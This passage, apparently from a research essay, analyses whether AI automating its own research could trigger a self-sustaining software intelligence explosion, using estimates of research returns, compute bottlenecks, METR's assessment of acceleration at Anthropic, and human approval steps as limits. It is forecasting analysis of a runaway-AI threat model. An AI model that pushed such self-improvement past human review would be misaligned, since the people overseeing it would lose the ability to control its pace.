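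The fifth case, the chess program Stockfish, had the best data, and its r was only 0.825. Erdil and colleagues found statistically significant evidence that research effort had affected Stockfish's progress, but they considered it weak because they could not rule out other explanations, such as programmers joining a project because it is already improving quickly. They also warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the image recognition example, probably overstates r substantially for chess.

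Eth and Davidson treat image recognition as the most relevant of the five and argue that its figure may underestimate the r that applies to a software explosion. It measures only the reduction in compute needed to train a system of fixed ability. A company could use the saved compute to train a larger and more capable model, and better methods can also produce abilities that no earlier system had. They therefore count any improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's total intellectual output as running twice as many copies would. They also cite preliminary work at Epoch AI that found r at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

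For language models, Eth and Davidson assume that efficiency doubles every six months, a value between two existing estimates. Ho and colleagues estimated eight months in 2024, but their figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining. A price-based estimate of about four months also includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. For the same growth in research effort, moving from eight months to six raises r by a third. Six months is a reasonable guess, but it shows how much the estimate of r can depend on a judgement about the data.

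### Papers, people and chips

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest, but the uncertainty ranges were again wide.

The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, which were inspired mainly by work on image recognition. A count of language papers leaves that work out, but adding every paper on image recognition would include much research that never helped language models.

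Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put the yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms, so 1.1 means a threefold rise) at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. About two thirds of the research money went on compute, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

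Changing the measure of effort thus cuts r for language models from about 1.9 to just under 1. The second measure is also biased, because it leaves out people outside OpenAI whose ideas the company used. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

Data on results are also sparse. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was steady. That assumption is wrong if reasoning models sped up progress after 2024.

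The numbers of researchers and chips also grew together, so the historical record cannot show how much the researchers would have achieved with a fixed supply of chips. A software explosion would have to happen under that condition. If experiments need chips as much as the spending shares suggest, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1.

### What experiments could add

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing statistics and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest training models with different combinations of algorithms and data to see which accounts for the progress. The small-scale experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website was a test of this kind, and it found that data mattered more.

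Another experiment would be to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. If a team with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle than the spending shares imply. Researchers could also check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in much larger ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could test most of their ideas with little compute.

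Only a few companies have enough chips to run the largest versions of these tests. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but companies could collect them in an afternoon.

### The September calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's loop by multiplying three numbers. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

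(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

One estimate of r, the return to research, starts from the estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year. It also relies on the assumption that research effort triples each year, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an r of ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

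The last number, about 6.5, comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

They had almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so they calculated how large it would need to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, one extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

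To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, so they took the starting point as no benefit. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Spread over 16 points, that is:

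4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

The loop's strength is therefore about 0.56 (1 × ln 1.09 × 6.5). If a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it gains 4.5 ECI points, and at 9% per point its research effort rises by about 47%. But with r at 1, research effort must double to keep progress going at the same rate, so people and new chips have to supply the rest.

### How much could the answer change?

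The return to research depends on how fast software improves, and published estimates of that rate range from a few-fold to tenfold a year. The table repeats the calculation with four of these estimates, leaving the growth of research effort and the fourfold gain in productivity unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
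|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. However, the higher estimates cover more recent years, when research effort probably grew faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share has become or how much it added to research effort. The return, r, is also estimated as a ratio of two growth rates, the shortcut that Erdil and colleagues warned about. If the shortcut overstates r here as well, the true value is below 0.56.

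The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it depends on software and chips being interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped large training runs far more than small ones. If future improvements also need ever larger runs, doubling efficiency on the same chips may add fewer than 4.5 points.

The gain in research effort is the least reliable input. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only the work people do. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, with compute making up much of the rest. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling what people get done raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4). That is 3% per ECI point, which lowers the strength of the loop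 to about 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without relying on self-reported productivity. The method multiplies γ, the value of more capable AI workers relative to more numerous ones, by the share of research spending that goes to running them. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if that share were at least half. No company publishes this figure. It was probably small before 2026, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is changing quickly.

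Another problem with the 9% figure is that it is an average over 16 points of progress, while the loop's present strength depends on how much the next point would add. Cunningham and colleagues think that amount is rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they don't rule out that it soon will be.

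### Naam's case for a weaker loop

The same month, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Most of this difference could come from how much AI helps researchers. If the gain is 1.3 to 1.6 times instead of four, Cunningham and colleagues' formula shows the loop falling short by a factor of five to ten, as Naam describes. Counting labour as a third of research effort has nearly the same effect, since the loop then needs to be about five times stronger. Naam's range is therefore plausible if the fourfold figure is in doubt.

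Much of Naam's evidence concerns how little AI can do alone. In OpenAI's records of its own research, models working without human help completed 86% of the shortest tasks, which would take a person under 15 minutes. They reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. Naam also cites Anthropic's chart of its research, in which Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of the work but completes none of it autonomously.

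He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable. The flat trend at OpenAI is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give better models harder or vaguer jobs. He has strong evidence that AI could not take over research today. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the current loop, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still make a researcher much faster. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires only that better AI adds enough to the total research effort, even if it can't work alone.

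Naam also argues that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money, and that progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports similar conclusions from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely but do not rule one out, since r can still be above 1. Naam's last point is easier to test, and METR's November report is directly relevant to it.

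### How much faster do researchers work?

Reports that AI raises productivity can be wrong. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but they thought it was saving them time. They overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026).

The models have improved enormously since then, but the trial has been hard to repeat. METR (2026) began a new one in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but in February it called the results unreliable because too many programmers, unwilling to work without AI, had declined to take part. Those who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would tend to understate AI's benefit.

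In a METR survey reported in May 2026, technical workers estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. METR warned that surveys usually give higher figures than field experiments. The same month, in a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's internal survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge how they would have done without AI.

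A better trial might give half of a company's teams the newest model and the other half the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, which should reduce refusals. The trial would also measure the effect of a few extra ECI points, which is close to the number that Cunningham and colleagues need.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge, which has risen eightfold. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double their output. The eightfold rise suggests that other work limited them less than this. Kwa found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard model he tried.

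Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. One reader commenting on his note offered another explanation from experience with product development. The reader's team could now try out more ideas in code, but found good ones about as often as before. If Anthropic's researchers use agents in the same way, much of the extra code may come from tests that would not previously have been worth running.

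By October 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's chat system, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

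Even so, the jump shows how quickly the calibration could go out of date. At 15% per ECI point, productivity doubles every 4.5 points. If the new model were less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 and the staff were right about their productivity, the loop would have passed the threshold. Both conditions are doubtful, and the calculation again counts only people's work.

### Has progress accelerated?

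If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell whether they were (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Claude Mythos Preview looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and Anthropic might have produced the jump with an unusually large amount of training compute that it could not keep increasing.

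The scores of publicly released models still don't show clearly how strong the loop is. On the ECI, the best scores have risen fairly steadily since 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a step up at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress, but he argues that the acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included.

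Those models are the main new evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and included three models the company had finished training between July and October but not released.

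AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. Considering other evidence as well, METR estimated that progress had probably sped up by a factor of about 2, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

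The result depends partly on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look relatively worse than they are.

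Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the overall gain because it favours tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. The article also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which weakens the explanation that Todd had considered in May. It was much less sure what had caused it, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's growing contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. On these numbers, that contribution made Anthropic's progress about 1.6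 times as fast, far less than the 12-fold gain in the staff polls.

Critics objected to how much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some also thought that the company's progress was driven by spending on compute, which was growing even faster. METR's finding about training runs does not fully rule this out, since a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster.

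Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

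The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

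Successive estimates of the speed-up have also risen. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's 1.9 times, all within about six weeks. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer, unreleased models, so the rise does not mean that progress sped up by that much in six weeks.

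A doubled pace is also compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself. Anthropic kept adding staff and chips during the year, and METR's measurement includes their effect. A one-time gain from better coding agents would also have raised the pace for a while. To identify a self-sustaining loop, METR would need to see the pace keep rising by more than the new staff and chips could explain. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

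## Could a fixed stock of computers stop it?

Anthropic kept adding chips throughout the period METR studied, so its record can't show what would happen to a company with a fixed number of chips. Such a company could still run more AI researchers as its software improved. But they would have to share the same chips for their experiments, some of their discoveries might help only in training runs larger than the company's chips could handle, and each new model might still take months to train.

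### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to final training runs. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The estimate is based on press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even the top of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

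The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while people restart failed jobs or look for bugs.

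Companies probably wouldn't spend so much on experiments if they could get the same results by thinking harder. But the figures don't show how much of that spending a better researcher could avoid. A company that already knows which ideas work should need fewer experiments, so companies that copy the leaders ought to spend a larger share on final training runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

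### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If every discovery takes one experiment and one researcher to run it, adding 900 researchers will not produce more discoveries, because they will have no chips to work with.

Now suppose that a larger staff can plan more carefully, so that each time the number of researchers quadruples, the company needs half as many experiments for each discovery. The same chips then produce discoveries twice as fast with 400 researchers as with 100, and ten times as fast with 10,000.

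Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is zero in the first example, where the company has to use labour and compute in fixed proportions, and 1 in the second. If σ is below 1, extra labour speeds up research only to a certain ceiling. If it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The usual formula is:

pace of progress = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

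K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and w is the weight of compute in research. K and L both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). The table shows how much faster progress becomes as L grows and K stays at 1, with compute and labour weighted equally.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
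| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.3 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | 250,000 times | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, a software loop on fixed chips speeds up when λ exceeds β (that is, when r is above 1). This is the same condition as in Jones's equation without experiments.

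If σ is exactly 1, the condition is harder to meet, because only the labour part of research effort grows. The spending shares suggest that compute makes up two thirds of research effort. In that case, a third of λ has to exceed β, so r has to be above 3. That is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates all fall short once experiments are included.

If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. But in that case a fixed staff of human researchers could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration, but with σ at 0.83, a company that automated its research could still speed it up many times over before the fixed stock of computers limited further gains.

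### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by spending a larger share of their budget on compute, compute can substitute for labour and σ is above 1; if the share falls, σ is below 1.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, chip prices from rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI's records of released models.

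Their simpler analysis, which counts calculations, gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that when calculations became 1% cheaper relative to pay, companies used about 2.6% more of them per employee. This suggests that a shortage of chips would not stop a software loop.

The other analysis counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. For example, if training a model takes one unit of compute, a company with 1,000 units for research can run 1,000 full-size tests. If models later take 100 units each, a company with ten times as much research compute can run only 100. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though calculations became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if they could not do without the tests. This analysis gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible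 in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The same purchases thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many tests if a model of fixed ability is enough for each test. But if tests have to keep pace with the best models, the chips can't run any more of them than before, because better software improves the best models as much as it improves the tests.

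There is some evidence that the size of an experiment matters. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. The training that produces reasoning models would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers can still learn a lot from a test at a thousandth of full size if they know how to extrapolate from it. But a fixed reduction in test size doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI researchers would change it only if they learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests.

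Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute in the company's training runs. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong. According to Epoch AI's figures, in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute outside its final training runs as on the runs themselves. The error would not affect σ if the ratio had always been nine, but it could distort both results if the ratio has changed over the years.

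The first result also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe 0.89 as similar to the main result, but it is below the threshold of 1 while the main result is above it, although the margin of error for 0.89 includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

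### Is a factory a good comparison?

Sceptics can also take σ from economists' studies of labour and machinery in other industries. An article from Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a software explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the formula with equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that progress could never reach six times today's speed, however many AI researchers were added. Other economic estimates of σ imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

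Tom Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than nearly all of these estimates.

One reason is that the amount of labour per machine in factory studies typically varies by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The studies also measure what happens when a firm has more workers, not when its workers think faster or more cleverly. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. A washing-machine factory would presumably gain much less from better workers, because they would still have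 to make every machine, whereas AI researchers can skip a bad experiment, stop it early or run it on a smaller model.

Firms also adapt. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods than over a year or two. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms invent new ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks. They could also turn to improvements that take little experimental compute, such as better scaffolds. If any route to better AI avoids the bottleneck, the company can take it.

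Davidson's remaining arguments are easier to dispute. He points out that sceptics overlook how more efficient software allows more experiments on the same compute. If they answer that only near-full-size experiments count, he replies that the world has been able to run fewer of those over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is a good objection to the claim that such experiments are indispensable. However, the number of researchers also grew rapidly during that decade, and the growth of the training runs may itself have produced much of what looked like software progress.

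He also rejects the ceilings as too low. He finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could not speed it up 30-fold. This is an informed guess, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited intellectual help.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson sets at one half. With σ at 0.83, that gives his ceiling of 32 times. A weight of two thirds, the share of research money that Ho and Whitfill assigned to compute, lowers the ceiling to less than 8 times, and a weight of one third raises it to 243 times. Someone who accepts Davidson's range for σ could therefore still expect chips to limit research quite early.

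On his own assumptions, they would do so only later. If automation multiplies research labour by 100, research runs at 6 times today's pace with a σ of 0.83 and 10 times with a σ of 1. With a million times the labour, the figures are 24 and 1,000. Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck but still gives about 15% to software progress of that size in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

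### Improvements that need larger training runs

Even if AI researchers could test their ideas with little compute, the ideas might not work well on the chips available. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers with one component changed at a time, such as the method for adjusting the weights, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy.

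Most changes saved less than half of the compute, and the savings overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM network design with the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together delivered only 7.9-fold. Something else had to explain most of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they trained the models at several sizes. A modern transformer and one with 2017 components improved at nearly the same rate as they grew, so the later inventions saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

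Extended to the large training runs of 2023, this trend makes the early transformer about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM. The Chinchilla ratio of text to weights, which also matters more in large runs, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. With everything else included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, and these two inventions account for more than 10 of them.

In very small training runs, by contrast, software may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the same period. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in performance every two years, would have given a 32-fold improvement in ten years. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still train larger models than these, but it would lose the efficiency gains that come from applying older inventions to ever larger training runs.

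The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, about a hundred-thousandth of a large training run in 2023. The two inventions still explain most of the progress if the measured difference between the growth rates is wrong by 25% in either direction, but the error could be larger. Hardly anyone has tried to tune large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on data or post-training. Ho notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which suggests that the gains came from better data.

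### An extreme case

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what could happen if all improvements needed scale. Normally, researchers assume that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T. In the extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 leaves it at 10,000 because T is now the smaller number. A software loop on fixed chips would accelerate or fade as usual until A reached 100, after which better algorithms would no longer improve the AI.

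The model also shows how growth in compute can be mistaken for software progress. Suppose A stays at 1,000 while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. The usual method attributes a factor of ten to the extra compute and the remaining factor of ten to better software, even though the software has not changed.

Something similar may have happened with language models. A company that trained ever larger transformers without inventing anything would still pull further ahead of the LSTM each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. If researchers have counted this kind of gain as a return on their work, they have overestimated r.

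A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Cunningham and colleagues quote the study's rates of software progress as 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume in their September calibration, r would be 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones.

The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because most of that effort went into large models. The same point is the main reply to the whole argument. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger training runs and had little reason to look for ones that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed chips might find such methods. University laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some research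 of this kind.

Nobody knows how many such methods exist. Ho suspects that large improvements at a fixed scale are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. This argument is weaker if people haven't looked very hard, and weaker still for data, because a company could build better simulated environments for its models to practise in without enlarging its training runs. But better data may also help large models more than small ones.

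A fixed stock of chips also leaves some room for larger training runs. If final training takes only a tenth of research compute, a company could make its next run up to ten times as large by suspending everything else. In the extreme model, a tenfold rise in T raises capability a hundredfold, as long as the algorithms are good enough to use it. But the company can do this only once, and it has to stop experimenting during the run.

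### Waiting for the next model

A new model also takes time to train. Epoch AI put the training time for GPT-4.5 at three to five and a half months. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, a company could complete only four rounds of improvement a year, however many AI researchers it had.

Eth and Davidson treat training time and the compute needed for experiments as the two main obstacles to a software explosion. They expect training time to slow progress, but think companies could shorten the runs as their software improved. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would let the same chips train an equally good model in 9 days instead of 90.

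Companies have usually used such gains to train better models rather than to shorten training runs. Training a good image-recognition system took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, and language models now need much less compute to reach a given ability, yet the largest runs still last for months. A company that used a tenfold gain to shorten its runs would have to give up a tenfold gain in effective compute. If software now improves three- to tenfold a year, that is one to two years of progress.

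The sacrifice would be much smaller once AI did the research. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation could cut the doubling time of software efficiency to a month or two. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take between three and seven months. The company would make the sacrifice once and could then train about 40 models a year instead of four. It could shorten training further by spreading a run over more of its chips, but that would leave fewer chips for experiments.

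During the months of a pretraining run, the company's AI researchers could also look for improvements to the next run and work on scaffolds, post-training and faster code, none of which has to wait for new pretraining. The length of pretraining therefore limits how often the company can replace its base model, but it can keep improving the rest of the system between runs.

Shorter runs depend on algorithms that work at a smaller scale, because a run that lasts a tenth as long on the same chips uses a tenth of the compute. If capability is A × T, a company can raise A from 100 to 1,000, cut T from 100 to 10, and get the same capability of 10,000 in a tenth of the time. In the extreme model, where capability is min(A, T) × T, the same change reduces it from 10,000 to 100. A company whose best methods work only in very large runs would have to keep waiting for those runs to finish. In the meantime,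 it could speed up only through post-training, scaffolds and more efficient use of its existing model.

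## Which conditions would make the process self-contained?

Even if a company found ways around the limits of its chips, faster research would use up other inputs faster. Someone has to choose the problems and judge the results, the models need training data, and the company needs tests hard enough to show which of two strong models is better. If a growing amount of any of these has to come from outside, the outside supply limits how fast the loop can go.

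A process is self-contained if it produces every input that has to grow. Inputs that can stay the same may come from anywhere. For example, an AI company can keep buying electricity, because the same chips use about the same amount every month. It can also keep relying on the same human staff. If the staff can approve 100 changes a month, research can go ten times as fast as long as each approval covers ten times as much progress. But if every small improvement still needs its own approval, the staff will limit how fast research can go.

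Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, requires a loop that is both self-contained and strong enough not to fade. A self-contained loop can still fade if the returns to research effort are too low. Progress could accelerate for years at a company that depended on new chips and outside experts, as long as it could keep buying them, but its loop would not be self-contained.

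### Work that still needs people

A few human tasks can hold back a large automated workforce. Suppose the steps in research must be done one after another, and people do the steps that take 10% of the time. Even if AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If people do only 1%, the limit is 100 times.

These limits rise if AI keeps taking over tasks. If the part done by humans halves every year, the limit rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. This is the intuition behind Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. How quickly AI learns the last few tasks may therefore matter more than how many tasks people do today.

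Chan and colleagues note that there is no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how tightly they would limit progress. The tasks usually suggested are choosing problems and judging results, which researchers often call "taste". The evidence on AI's ability to choose problems is fairly encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study with more than 100 language researchers in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would succeed.

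A good rating for an untested idea is weak evidence, though. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also began with reasonable ideas but judged them badly.

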